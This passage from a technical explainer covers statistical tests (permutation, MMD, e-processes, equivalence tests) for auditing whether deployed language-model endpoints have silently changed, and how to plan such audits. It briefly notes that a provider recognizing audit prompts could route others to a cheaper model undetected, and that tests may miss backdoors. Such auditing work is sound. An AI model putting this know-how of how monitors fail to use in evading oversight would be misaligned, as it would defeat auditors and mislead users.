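The original weights gave false-alarm rates close to 5% for dependent samples, and all the tests detected a large shift in the average every time. Chwialkowski and colleagues used centered weights for samples of unequal size, with worse results. They compared synthetic sounds, treating each stretch of 20 audio values as one observation. The permutation test raised a false alarm at least 96% of the time. The wild bootstrap's false-alarm rate was 14.5% with samples of 300 and 200, and fell only to 11.4% with samples of 900 and 600. Its power rose from 60% to 99.5% as the samples grew.

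The method's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. It assumes that the distribution stays the same within each log, that dependence fades quickly enough, and that the two logs are independent of each other. A daily or weekly cycle violates the first assumption. The kernel must also be bounded and smooth, a condition that a Gaussian kernel on embeddings meets. An auditor with 30 outputs has little reason to trust the threshold, given the excess that remained with hundreds.

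### Studentized statistics and circular shifts

Another approach is to keep the shuffle but studentize the statistic. The auditor divides the difference in averages by an estimate of its standard error that accounts for dependence, such as one based on the variation between blocks. In the original order, the estimate includes the factor √F. Shuffling removes the dependence, and the estimate falls accordingly. The ratio is approximately standard normal in both cases, so the shuffled threshold is correct in large samples. If the outputs are exchangeable, the test is also valid in finite samples, provided the auditor recomputes the standard error after each shuffle. Ritzwoller and colleagues recommend studentizing because it offers both guarantees.

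*Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (Romano and Tirlea, 2020) proves a result of this type for tests of whether neighboring observations are correlated. If the series is uncorrelated but still dependent, the false-alarm rate of such a test can come arbitrarily close to 100% when the test statistic is not studentized, even in large samples. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) extends the approach to regression and to a test for a steady upward or downward trend. An auditor could use the trend test on a daily refusal rate to look for gradual drift.

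Neither result covers a two-sample MMD test. A difference in averages has a normal distribution in large samples, so dependence changes only its scale. The MMD's limit is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, and dependence can change each weight by a different factor. Studentizing divides by a single standard error, which can't correct for these different changes, so it is better suited to single scores such as refusals or answer lengths.

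Circular shifts preserve almost all the dependence. The auditor joins the end of the log to its beginning and moves the boundary between "reference" and "current" around the circle, keeping every output in order. Song explains that this is finite-sample valid if rotating the whole sequence does not change its distribution. Ordinary logs do not meet this condition, because the last output is not a neighbor of the first. A gap of several months between the reference and current periods also violates it.

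Time shifts work better for testing whether two data streams are linked than for testing whether they have the same distribution. In *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*, Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2026) test whether two streams show events at the same time, as when two detectors record a gravitational wave. They shift one stream relative to the other and prove finite-sample limits on false positives when each stream's distribution is constant over time. Chwialkowski and colleagues note that an earlier shift method for testing independence does not carry over to two-sample tests.

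### Bounds for logs that are nearly exchangeable

An auditor who believes that the dependence in a log is weak can bound its effect on the false-alarm rate using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If the joint distribution of the log is within δ of an exchangeable one, the false-alarm rate is at most α + δ, because the probability of an alarm is at most α under the exchangeable distribution and differs by at most δ between the two.

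This can be useful when dependence comes from rare incidents. If 1% of comparable periods contain a routing fault that makes answers arrive in runs, and outputs in the other 99% are exchangeable, a test at level 0.05 has a false-alarm rate of at most 6%.

The bound is usually too loose to be useful when weak dependence runs throughout a log. With 120 normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.05 between neighbors, a standard inequality gives a δ of at most 0.27, which guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 32%. The variance formula suggests that the real rate for a difference in averages is about 6%. With a correlation of 0.5, δ is close to 1, so the bound puts no useful limit on the false-alarm rate.

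In *Monte Carlo testing*, Barber and Ramdas (2026) prove more refined bounds on the false-alarm rate of tests that compare the data with simulated copies. If the distribution of a copy, given the data, is always within ε of the correct null distribution, the rate is at most α + ε. If the two are close only on average over possible datasets, the bound is α + √(2ε). These bounds apply to a shuffled log if the correct null distribution is the distribution of the outputs' order given their contents. ε then measures how far the real order is from uniformly random. An auditor can't estimate ε from a single log without assuming a model of the dependence.

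Barber and Ramdas also prove a bound of 2α that holds however strongly the data and each copy depend on each other. It requires that, given some hidden variable, the data and the copy are independent draws from the same distribution. A shuffled version of a dependent log does not meet this condition, because shuffling removes the runs and so changes the distribution. This is why the false-alarm rates in Song's experiment could far exceed 10%. The bound would be useful to an auditor who could simulate realistic logs from the unchanged service, but simulating such logs is much harder than shuffling a real one.

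### Randomizing the order of queries

An auditor who sends the prompts can sometimes assign the labels at random instead of assuming they are random. Ronald Fisher served the cups in his tea experiment in random order, so his test did not require the cups to be independent. Ritzwoller and colleagues trace randomization as a basis for statistical inference to that work.

The same idea works when the auditor can query the reference and current endpoints during the same period. For example, the auditor might compare a reseller's endpoint with the vendor's own API, or a new version of a model with an old version the vendor still serves. The auditor fixes a list of prompts and times, then randomly assigns each query to an endpoint. If the choice of endpoint has no effect on the outputs, the endpoint labels are independent of everything that happened during the audit. Shuffling the labels is then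 valid at any sample size, even if outputs vary with the hour or resemble those produced just before or after them.

The shuffle has to follow the same rule that originally assigned queries to endpoints. If the auditor sends four queries an hour for six hours, two to each endpoint in random order, the auditor should shuffle only within each hour. Each hour has six possible assignments, so there are 6⁶, or 46,656, in total. If the kernel compares only answers to the same prompt, the four queries in an hour should use one prompt.

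Queries to the same endpoint also must not influence one another. Each should start a new conversation, with any account-level memory switched off. Caching is a problem if each endpoint has its own cache, because copies of a cached answer would then all fall in the same endpoint's sample.

Separate server loads cause the same difficulty. Two endpoints may serve the same model with the same long-run distribution of answers, but one may be overloaded for an afternoon while the other is not. Random order protects only against conditions that affect both endpoints. A local copy of the published weights, for example, is not affected by heavy load on the provider's servers.

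An auditor who suspects such effects can query both endpoints over several days and swap their labels for whole days at a time. The test is valid if the days are independent and, under the null hypothesis, swapping the two endpoints' outputs within a day does not change their joint distribution. As with repeat users, the auditor needs at least six days to reach the 0.05 level.

Randomization cannot help when the reference outputs come from an old model snapshot that no longer exists. Every reference output came before every current one, so the date determines the label and the auditor could not randomize it. If outputs within each period depend on one another throughout, the period is the only safe unit to shuffle. Only two labelings are then possible, and both give the same MMD, so the p-value is always 1.

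The auditor can do better by spreading the original snapshot over several days, far enough apart for the days to be roughly independent. With four days before and four after, the smallest possible p-value from shuffling whole days is 2/70, or 0.029. This still assumes that days from the two periods are exchangeable if the model has not changed. A seasonal rise in server load that alters the answers would break that assumption, and the test could not distinguish it from a change to the model.

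## Checking the same model again and again

A permutation test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α for one comparison. A monitor repeats the comparison every day or every hour, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over time. An auditor who tests an unchanged model daily with a false-alarm rate of 5% can expect about 18 false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in m tests is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ, which in this example passes 50% on the 14th day.

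With the Bonferroni correction, the auditor runs each daily test at 0.05/365, or 0.000137, which limits the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%. To raise an alarm at that level, the auditor needs at least 7,299 random shuffles, because the p-value from B shuffles can't fall below 1/(B + 1). The auditor also needs at least nine outputs per side, because with eight per side, even perfectly separated samples give a p-value of 0.000155, which is above the threshold.

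The correction also reduces power. In the earlier refusal example, the test on 20 answers had 76% power against a rise from 10% to 30%. At level 0.000137, an alarm requires nine refusals instead of five, and power falls to 11%.

If a change lasts, each daily test is another chance to detect it, so daily tests at the strict level would detect this one within a week 57% of the time. If the auditor instead tested the week's 140 answers together, at level 0.05/52, the power would be above 99% for the same number of queries. But a sudden, large change might then go unnoticed for days.

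*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) found the same loss of power within single conversations. Standard drift detectors calibrated to limit false alarms over a whole 100-turn conversation could detect only very large drops in quality.

### When every check uses the same reference

Daily tests are rarely independent, because the auditor usually compares each new sample with the same stored reference sample. If the reference sample happens to be unusual, the error affects every later test.

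Suppose the auditor compares average answer lengths at level 0.05, using samples of equal size that are large enough for the averages to be roughly normal. If the reference average matches the model's true average, only 0.6% of the daily tests raise a false alarm, or about two a year. If the reference average is two standard errors off, 22% raise one, or about 80 a year. Roughly one reference sample in 22 is at least that far off. The expected number of false alarms over all possible reference samples is 18 a year, but half of those samples would produce fewer than seven.

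The Bonferroni correction is still valid here because it allows any dependence between the tests. But a second alarm from the same reference sample is weak confirmation of the first. An auditor who can still query the reference model should collect a new reference sample before repeating the test. If the model no longer exists, the auditor can set aside part of the snapshot for this purpose before monitoring begins. A larger reference sample also helps. With ten times as many reference outputs, a sample that is unlucky by two standard errors would cause about 30 false alarms a year instead of 80.

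### Searching for the date of a change

An auditor with a long log may try to find when the model changed by comparing the outputs before and after every possible date. This is also repeated testing, even if the auditor searches the log only once, because each date requires its own test.

Song measured how testing many possible splits affects the false-alarm rate, using simulated sequences of 120 independent observations, five statistics, including the MMD, and three numbers of dimensions. Thresholds set for a split after observation 60 gave false-alarm rates of 0.042 to 0.057 at that split. When Song applied the same thresholds to the largest value over all splits from 24 to 96, the rates rose to between 0.301 and 0.512. These rates are below the 0.98 expected from 73 independent tests because neighboring splits share most of their data.

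Song brought false-alarm rates back to between 0.041 and 0.061 by calibrating the whole search. Song simulated 10,000 sequences without a change, took the largest value over all splits in each, and set the threshold from those maxima. An auditor can do the same by permutation, shuffling the outputs and repeating the entire search each time. If the outputs are exchangeable, this test is valid at any sample size.

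A valid alarm can still give the wrong date for a change. In one of Song's experiments, a statistic based on nearest neighbors detected 499 of 500 changes, but its median estimate placed the change at observation 34, when it actually came after observation 60. A distance-based statistic closely related to the MMD detected 487 and was typically off by two observations.

The search's calibration is also valid for only one search. An auditor who repeats the search each morning with one more day of data is again monitoring the model, and the calibration doesn't cover those repeated searches.

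### Which false-alarm rate to control

A monitor can limit false alarms in several ways, and the choice greatly affects power. The table applies four limits to the refusal example, with 20 new answers a day and independent daily tests.

| What the auditor limits | Level of each daily test | Daily power against a rise from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per check, to 5% | 0.05 | 76% |
| Average time to a false alarm, to at least a year | 0.0027 | 39% |
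| Chance of any false alarm within a year, to 5% | 0.00014 | 11% |
| Chance of a false alarm at any time, to 5% | 0.03 on day 1, 0.0000002 on day 365 | 58% on day 1, 0.5% on day 365 |

The last row divides the 5% among infinitely many days, giving day s a share proportional to 1/s². The shares in any such division must add up to 5%, so they eventually become tiny. This makes late changes hard to detect, which Song lists as an open problem.

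If each daily test has a false-alarm rate of 1/365, the average time to a false alarm is one year, but the chance of one within the first year is 63%, and one is certain eventually. This may be acceptable to an engineering team that investigates each alarm privately, but an auditor who intends to accuse a provider in public has more reason to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

### Kernel monitors with a target time to false alarm

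*Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) presents a kernel monitor whose average time to a false alarm can be chosen in advance. After each new output, the monitor computes the MMD between a fixed reference sample and the latest W outputs.

Consecutive windows share all but one output. If one window does not raise an alarm, the next is therefore less likely to do so. A threshold with the right false-alarm rate for the first window gives a lower, unknown rate afterward, which makes the monitor slower to detect real changes. Cobb and colleagues correct for this by simulation:

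1. Choose the target average time μ, in outputs, and set α = 1/μ.
2. Remove 2W − 1 random outputs from the reference sample and treat them as a stream of new outputs. Keep the rest as the reference.
3. Compute the MMD for each of the W successive windows in this stream.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Set the first threshold so that a share α of the simulated streams exceeds it. Discard those streams, set the second threshold from the streams that remain, and continue in the same way through all W windows.
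6. Use the last threshold for every later window.

With 1,000 reference outputs and windows of 25, the average time to a false alarm was within about 1% of the target for targets from 128 to 1,024 outputs. Two earlier methods typically missed their targets by 15% to 25%. The more accurate thresholds did not reduce power. On medical images, with 20,000 reference scans and a target of 5,000, the monitor averaged 4,949 scans before a false alarm. When the scans began coming from a different hospital, it raised an alarm after an average of 53 scans.

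These figures are averages over many reference samples, so any single monitor could miss its target by more. The method also assumes that all outputs are independent, and it needs a reference sample far larger than the window. A reference sample of 30 outputs would be too small for a window of 25, because the simulation alone would require 49. The target is measured in outputs rather than days, so an auditor who collects 25 a day would reach 1,024 in about six weeks.

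### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-process lets the auditor check the evidence after every output and stop at any time, while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It measures the evidence as the wealth of an imaginary bettor.

In the refusal example, the auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the refusal rate has risen from 10% to 30%. Each refusal multiplies the wealth by 0.3/0.1, or 3. Each non-refusal multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the model has not changed, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 0.3/0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7/0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. The auditor raises an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α = 0.05.

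The limit on false alarms comes from Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville. The argument has four steps:

1. Under the null hypothesis, every bet is fair given all the earlier answers, so the expected wealth stays at 1.
2. Suppose the auditor stops betting when the wealth reaches 20, or after n answers if it never does. No stopping rule of this kind can make a profit from fair bets, so the expected wealth at the end is still 1.
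3. The wealth is never negative. If it reaches 20 with probability p, the expected wealth at the end is therefore at least 20p.
4. It follows that 20p ≤ 1, so p is at most 0.05. This holds for every n, and so for the whole life of the monitor.

More generally, an e-process is any nonnegative quantity whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, no matter when the auditor decides to stop. This definition allows bets that lose money on average when the null hypothesis is true, but not bets that make money.

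Three refusals in a row would raise an alarm at once, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which is above the threshold of 20. Over 20 answers, it takes six refusals to reach that threshold, whereas the single test needed five. The extra refusal is needed because the auditor can check the result after every answer. If the model changes before monitoring starts, the auditor needs a little over 20 answers on average to detect the change.

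This simple bet makes a late change much harder to detect, because the auditor loses money until the change happens. After a year without a change, at 20 answers a day, the auditor would need about nine months of answers at the new refusal rate to win back the losses. The auditor can avoid this by dividing the initial wealth into shares and starting a new bet with one share each day. If the share for day s is proportional to 1/s², detecting the same change takes about 100 answers, or five days, and the 5% limit still holds for as long as the monitor runs.

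E-detectors, which Song reviews, start new bets without dividing the wealth. One version adds up the wealth from all the bets and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 365 and one new bet a day, the average time to a false alarm is at least 365 days, and detecting the late change takes about two days. But the chance of a false alarm at some point is no longer limited to 5%.

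Dependent outputs are still a problem with betting. Suppose an unchanged service refuses 10% of prompts overall, but refusals come in runs, so the chance of another refusal right after one is 40%. The average multiplier after a refusal is then 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.78, or about 1.67. This favors the bettor, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. If whole sessions are independent, the auditor can place one bet per session instead, much like shuffling whole sessions in a permutation test.

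For deployed language models, Xie recommends methods that are valid at any stopping time, because people prompt the models repeatedly and choose which outputs to use. For interactive systems, Xie suggests asking whether the distribution of a score, given everything that came before, has changed. A fair bet would then need a multiplier that averages at most 1 given that history.

### A betting test for behavior

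The refusal bet requires the auditor to know the old rate and guess the new one. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a test that requires neither. They send each prompt to both the reference model and the current model, then score the answers from 0 to 1 for a behavior such as toxicity. A neural network φ, trained only on earlier pairs, learns to give higher values to reference scores than to current ones. It does much the same job as the MMD's witness function. Each new pair, with reference score b and current score b′, multiplies the wealth by

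[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε)

The network's values stay between −1/2 and 1/2, so the multiplier is never negative. If the two score distributions are the same, the numerator averages 1.

The tolerance ε lets the auditor ignore small changes. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the models as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of the chosen type can achieve. The null hypothesis is that this distance is at most ε. If the null hypothesis is true, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds exp(ε), so the bet does not favor the bettor. Setting ε to zero tests for any change in the scores.

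Richter and colleagues set ε to zero and tested versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral that they had fine-tuned to remove safety training. Each test used up to 2,000 prompts, in batches of 100. The test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that differed more. When both samples came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. They repeated this check only 24 times per model, so the proof is better evidence for the 5% limit than the experiment is.

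To choose a tolerance ε, Richter and colleagues measured a distance of 0.0038 between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test always detected the five versions they had fine-tuned on other tasks, using up to 4,000 prompts. It detected a version less often as they raised ε toward that version's actual distance from Llama 3. In a translation experiment, they set ε to 0.0072, the distance produced by a change of prompting style. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from a stronger translation model, Aya 23 8B, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples.

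A tolerance lowers the return on every bet. At ε = 0.0038, this alone would reduce the wealth to about 2% of its initial value over 1,000 pairs, so a change only slightly above the tolerance takes many prompts to detect. The limit on false alarms also depends on how well the auditor has measured the distance. For one fine-tuned model, the test raised alarms in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances that should have covered the change. A true rate of 5% would produce three or more alarms about 12% of the time, so these alarms could be due to chance or to an error in the estimated distance.

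The proof in the paper assumes that the wealth so far is independent of the next multiplier, which is not strictly true because the network learns from the same pairs that determined the wealth. But the argument still works if each new pair is independent of all earlier pairs, because the expected multiplier given the past is then at most 1. Answers to the same prompt may depend on each other through that prompt.

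Each bet also needs a new reference output, so an auditor relying on a snapshot of 200 stored outputs can make at most 200 bets. Richter and colleagues warn that the test may miss a backdoor that ordinary prompts don't trigger.

### When the judge drifts

Many monitors use another language model as a judge to score the outputs. If the judge's provider updates it, the scores can change even though the product hasn't. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) uses a second e-process to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the product.

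Before monitoring starts, the auditor collects anchors, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge regularly rescores randomly chosen anchors, and the second e-process tests whether the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores has changed. A worse product can't affect the anchors, so a real change in this gap must come from the judge.

Li ran the method on ratings of assistant answers and of summaries, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each. The judge scored one anchor after every five items. The table compares three ways of analyzing the anchor scores. The rolling z-test compares recent scores with the baseline at level 0.05 after every new anchor. Page–Hinkley, a classical detector, tracks accumulated deviations. Li set its threshold using 60 additional streams without a change. The last column covers a real change of judge, from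 Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores.

| Method | False alarms without a change (answers, summaries) | Change of judge detected (answers, summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |

The z-test was fast, but 16 of its 60 alarms on assistant answers and 10 of 60 on summaries came before the judge had changed. The e-process controlled false alarms but was slow to detect the change, taking a median of about 500 items.

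A stricter judge causes more trouble than a lenient one, because its lower scores look like a decline in the product. Li's method attributes a change in scores to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm or within a set number of items after it. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt and set that number to 300, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries. Half of these runs also included a real decline in the product. The method isn't meant to identify such a decline until the auditor has dealt with the judge.

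The anchors have to be scored often enough. In another experiment with a harsher judge, Li used 50 anchors instead of 200 and scored one after every 20 items. In 60 runs on assistant answers, only the judge had changed, but the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of them.

The e-process for the judge requires only that, given all earlier scores, the expected gap for an unchanged judge equals the baseline. The scores need not be independent or identically distributed. Drawing anchors at random makes this condition plausible, but it could fail if heavy server load made the judge harsher for an afternoon. The human scores must also remain a suitable standard.

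### Alarm rules in the field

The field studies of log-probability tracking and B3IT used neither p-values nor e-processes to decide when an endpoint had changed. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) required a difference that was large in absolute terms and far above the endpoint's recent average. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) required several days of small differences followed by several days of large ones.

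There were practical reasons for such rules. A Bonferroni correction for the roughly 375,000 hourly checks in the 2025 study would have required about 7.5 million shuffles per test. A strict p-value threshold would also have flagged real fluctuations too small to matter, which a minimum size filters out.

However, without a known false-alarm rate, nobody can tell how many of the 2025 study's suspected changes (0.86 per endpoint per year) were due to chance. Comparing each day with the day before also makes slow changes hard to detect. If a provider moved traffic to a new model over several weeks, adjacent days might never differ enough to raise an alarm. Song warns that once both windows contain only outputs from after a change, their distributions no longer differ.

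The 2026 study avoided this problem by comparing each day's answers with one stored reference sample. Requiring several days of small differences first also partly protects against a reference sample that happens to be unrepresentative, which would tend to produce large differences from the start. But the rule can't detect a fault that lasts less than four days or confirm a lasting change before the fourth day.

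A run of alarms is also weaker evidence of drift than it seems when every check uses the same reference. If daily tests at level 0.05 were independent, the chance of false alarms on four given days in a row would be about 1 in 160,000. With the unlucky reference in the earlier example, it is about 1 in 430.

An auditor can still let such a rule trigger a permutation test on new answers, as with the one-token monitors described earlier. The correction then has to cover only the permutation tests. If the auditor runs at most ten a year, each can run at level 0.005, which requires at least 199 shuffles and six outputs per side.

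## Designing and reading a small audit

### Who could use the test

A regulator that has assessed a model may want to know whether the public is still getting that model. The European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may demand access to a model through an API, to its weights or to the servers that host it. It may also order the provider to stop logging its queries, and appoint independent experts. With the weights, the Commission could generate a reference sample and compare it with a current sample collected through an ordinary customer account. It could repeat the comparison for as long as the model stays on sale.

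The regulation doesn't specify a statistical test, and enforcement has only begun. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission also asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations, in which outside assessors work inside a laboratory. These assessors could compare the model version they examined with the one in production by randomly assigning each query to one of the two.

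Customers of resellers have a similar question but less access. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides them with an open-source tool, which counts mismatched answers rather than using MMD.

So far, only researchers are known to have used permutation-calibrated MMD tests on language models. There is no public record of a regulator, an embedded assessor or a court using one. Richter and colleagues describe a hypothetical regulator, and they use a betting test. Mukherjee and Chang propose permutation-calibrated MMD as evidence in intellectual-property disputes, but they don't report anyone relying on it.

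### Planning an audit of five endpoints

Suppose an auditor wants to check whether five companies serve Llama 3 8B as Meta published it. The model dates from 2024, but Gao and colleagues measured the power of the MMD test on it, so the auditor can use their figures to plan the audit.

The auditor first writes down the question, which is whether the endpoint's answers to 25 fixed prompts have the same distribution as answers from the published weights at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Answers are sampled at temperature 1 and limited to 50 tokens. Each observation is one answer in a new conversation, so earlier turns can't influence it. The prompts are Wikipedia extracts in five languages. The endpoints return only text, so the auditor uses the Hamming kernel on characters and sets it to zero for answers to different prompts. The auditor records all of this in a dated plan before the real collection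 begins.

A few trial queries can expose mistakes in the setup. Gao and colleagues compared the number of tokens in their local prompts with the number each API reported. For Llama 3.1, the standard local software added the current date to the prompt, and the APIs apparently did not. Without this check, the audit would have compared answers to different prompts.

Next, the auditor divides α among the endpoints. Testing each of five endpoints at level 0.01 keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Extra sets of prompts would divide α further. When Gao and colleagues tested Groq's Llama 3.1 8B on coding tasks alone at level 0.01, 98% of the repeated tests rejected the endpoint. When they split that level among three sets of prompts, the share fell to 75%.

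To estimate power, the auditor alters copies of the model on a local machine and runs simulated audits on them, with the same level and decision rule as the real audit. Ten answers per prompt are clearly too few. With that many answers, level 0.01 and both precisions accepted as honest, Gao and colleagues rejected the 8-bit copy 7% of the time, the 4-bit copy 9% and the watermarked copy 30%.

Gao and colleagues measured power of at least 96% with 50 answers per prompt, but they tested at level 0.05 and accepted only one precision. At level 0.01, a power of 96% would fall to roughly 85–90%, and accepting a second precision would lower it further. The auditor should therefore estimate power by simulating the exact audit design. With 200 simulated audits, a power estimate of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

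An auditor outside the vendor cannot make altered copies of a closed model, but can estimate the test's power by collecting pilot answers from the endpoint under deliberate changes, such as a different system prompt or a cheaper model from the same vendor, and resampling them. The pilot needs to be several times larger than the planned sample, because two small pools differ by chance and resampling reproduces that difference as if it were real, which inflates the power estimate.

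### More prompts or more answers per prompt

The auditor also has to decide how to divide a fixed budget. The table gives the approximate power against two kinds of change for an audit with yes-or-no questions, the exact-match kernel, 250 answers from each side, and shuffling within prompts at level 0.05. In the last column, the auditor draws the prompts at random from a large pool, and the nine in ten prompts unaffected by the change still get an even split of yes and no answers.

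| Prompts × answers per prompt | Every prompt moves from 40% to 60% "yes" | One prompt in ten moves from 20% to 80% "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 5 | 51% | 46% |
| 25 × 10 | 70% | 59% |
| 10 × 25 | 89% | 63% |
| 5 × 50 | 96% | 44% |

If every prompt changes equally, it is better to use fewer prompts with more answers to each. The statistic adds up one distance per prompt, and each distance adds random variation. Halving the number of prompts and doubling the answers to each raises the signal-to-noise ratio by about 41%. But if only some prompts are sensitive, a short list may contain none of them. With five prompts, the chance of this is 59% (last column).

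Gao and colleagues found that power rose as they increased the number of prompts up to 100. They kept ten answers per prompt, so the total number of answers also grew, and their result doesn't show how to divide a fixed budget between prompts and answers per prompt. The audit's conclusion applies only to the prompts on the list, so a short list also narrows that conclusion. For the five endpoints, the auditor keeps 25 prompts and pays for 50 answers to each.

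### Running the audit and reporting it

Each endpoint now has to supply 1,250 answers, and rate limits may be a bigger obstacle than fees. Gao and colleagues aimed to collect each endpoint's answers within 24 hours, but their queries to Groq's Llama 3.1 70B for the Wikipedia task fell on 12 dates between August 2 and August 24. If a provider updates its model during that time, the sample mixes two versions. The auditor should record the time of every answer and send the prompts in random order, so that a fault lasting an hour doesn't affect only one prompt.

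The auditor then shuffles the labels 9,999 times within each prompt, using the random seed in the plan. With this many shuffles, a p-value near 0.01 has a typical error of 0.001, so a different seed would rarely change the verdict. Each endpoint has two p-values, one for each acceptable precision, and the auditor uses the larger.

Suppose the five p-values are 0.0001, 0.03, 0.22, 0.41 and 0.77. Only the first is below the 0.01 threshold and raises an alarm, and it is the lowest value that 9,999 shuffles can give. The second would have raised an alarm at level 0.05, but five unchanged endpoints would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or less about 14% of the time if the tests were independent. The auditor can't keep adding answers from that second endpoint until its p-value falls below 0.01, but can run a new audit with new answers and its own share of α, provided the report mentions both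 audits.

The report should list all five endpoints, since readers can't judge an accusation without knowing how many companies the auditor tested. It should also give the dates, settings, kernel, level, p-values, estimated distances and power against each simulated change. Publishing the endpoints' answers lets others check borderline verdicts. Gao and colleagues, for example, report rejection rates of 32% and 58% for Amazon's Llama 3 70B in two analyses, on either side of their 50% cutoff.

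### What silence means

The test raised no alarm for four of the five endpoints. This doesn't show that they serve the published model. As *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) points out, a test may fail to reject simply because it lacks power. How strongly these results support a match depends on which differences the test would have detected.

Suppose one provider in ten secretly runs the 8-bit copy and the others are honest. If the audit has 85% power at level 0.01, a non-significant result lowers the probability that a given provider runs the 8-bit copy from 10% to 1.7%. With 30% power at level 0.05, a non-significant result lowers it only to 7.6%.

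Published power figures can differ widely between similar experiments, so they are a poor substitute for the auditor's own estimates. Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) ran an MMD test with the Hamming kernel and 1,000 shuffles on compressed copies of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. Gao and colleagues had measured 79% power for an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, using similar prompts and the same maximum answer length.

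Cai and colleagues also simulated a provider that mixes the genuine 70B models with their 8-bit copies. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, power fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

When the test does not flag an endpoint, a useful report lists which changes the audit would probably have detected and which it would probably have missed: "We found no difference. In simulation, this audit detected an 8-bit copy of the model 85% of the time, but it would rarely detect one that answered only a fifth of requests." The test's guarantee covers only the answers the auditor received, so a provider that recognizes audit prompts could send other users' prompts to a cheaper model without being detected.

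### Tests that allow a small difference

With enough data, an ordinary test will detect differences too small to matter. A tolerance test, such as the betting test that Richter and colleagues use, allows a distance of up to ε under the null hypothesis. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the auditor can't set the threshold of an MMD tolerance test by permutation. If the null hypothesis allows the two distributions to differ, reference and current outputs are no longer exchangeable, so shuffling them doesn't reproduce the null distribution.

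For the case in which the distance is exactly ε, Zhou and colleagues instead use a normal approximation that becomes accurate only as the samples grow. *Nonasymptotic one-and two-sample tests in high dimension with unknown covariance structure* (2021) treats the same relaxed null hypothesis for MMD with bounds that hold at finite sample sizes.

Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing ε by measuring the distance between two distributions whose difference is already familiar. For example, an auditor could use the distance between the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of a model. They also found that some pairs of distributions are easier for a test to tell apart than others with the same MMD. Their version of the statistic therefore gives a larger distance when the outputs within each distribution are more alike.

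Testing against a tolerance requires more data. For an agent that chooses between two tools about equally often, an ordinary test needs about 100 choices per side to detect a change of 20 percentage points with 80% power. A test with a tolerance of 10 points needs about 310 per side to detect the same change.

When a tolerance test does not reject, Zhou and colleagues read the result as "within tolerance" rather than "identical". Even that reading is too strong for a small sample, because the test may have lacked the power to detect a distance above ε.

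An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the distance is at least a margin θ, and the auditor must collect enough evidence to reject it. The false-alarm rate then becomes the probability of wrongly declaring the models equivalent. Liu and Gandy's bootstrap version works as follows:

1. Compute the observed MMD between the two samples (not squared).
2. Resample each sample with replacement to estimate how far a sample of that size typically lies from its own distribution. Add the two distances.
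3. Repeat step 2 many times and take the 95th percentile of the sums, called η.
4. Declare equivalence if the observed MMD plus η is less than θ.

The rule relies on the triangle inequality, by which the true distance between the models can't exceed the observed distance plus the distance of each sample from its own model. Guaranteeing at least 80% power when the models are identical requires θ to be at least η plus the 80th percentile of the same sums. The table applies this formula to the two-tool agent, using large-sample approximations and expressing the margin as a difference in how often the agent chooses tool A.

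| Choices per side | Smallest margin with at least 80% power |
|---|---|
| 30 | 50 percentage points |
| 100 | 27 points |
| 250 | 17 points |
| 743 | 10 points |
| 2,971 | 5 points |

With 30 choices per side, the auditor could conclude only that the share had changed by less than 50 points. The triangle inequality makes this test conservative. A simpler test on the share itself, which checks separately that it hasn't risen or fallen by 10 points or more, would need about 430 choices per side instead of 743.

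Longer text may be harder still. Suppose two answers from the same model have an average similarity of 0.05, and answers from unrelated models have a similarity of zero. Two unrelated models are then only 0.32 apart. With 250 answers per side, the smallest margin is about 0.25, which is most of that distance, so a declaration of equivalence would mean very little.

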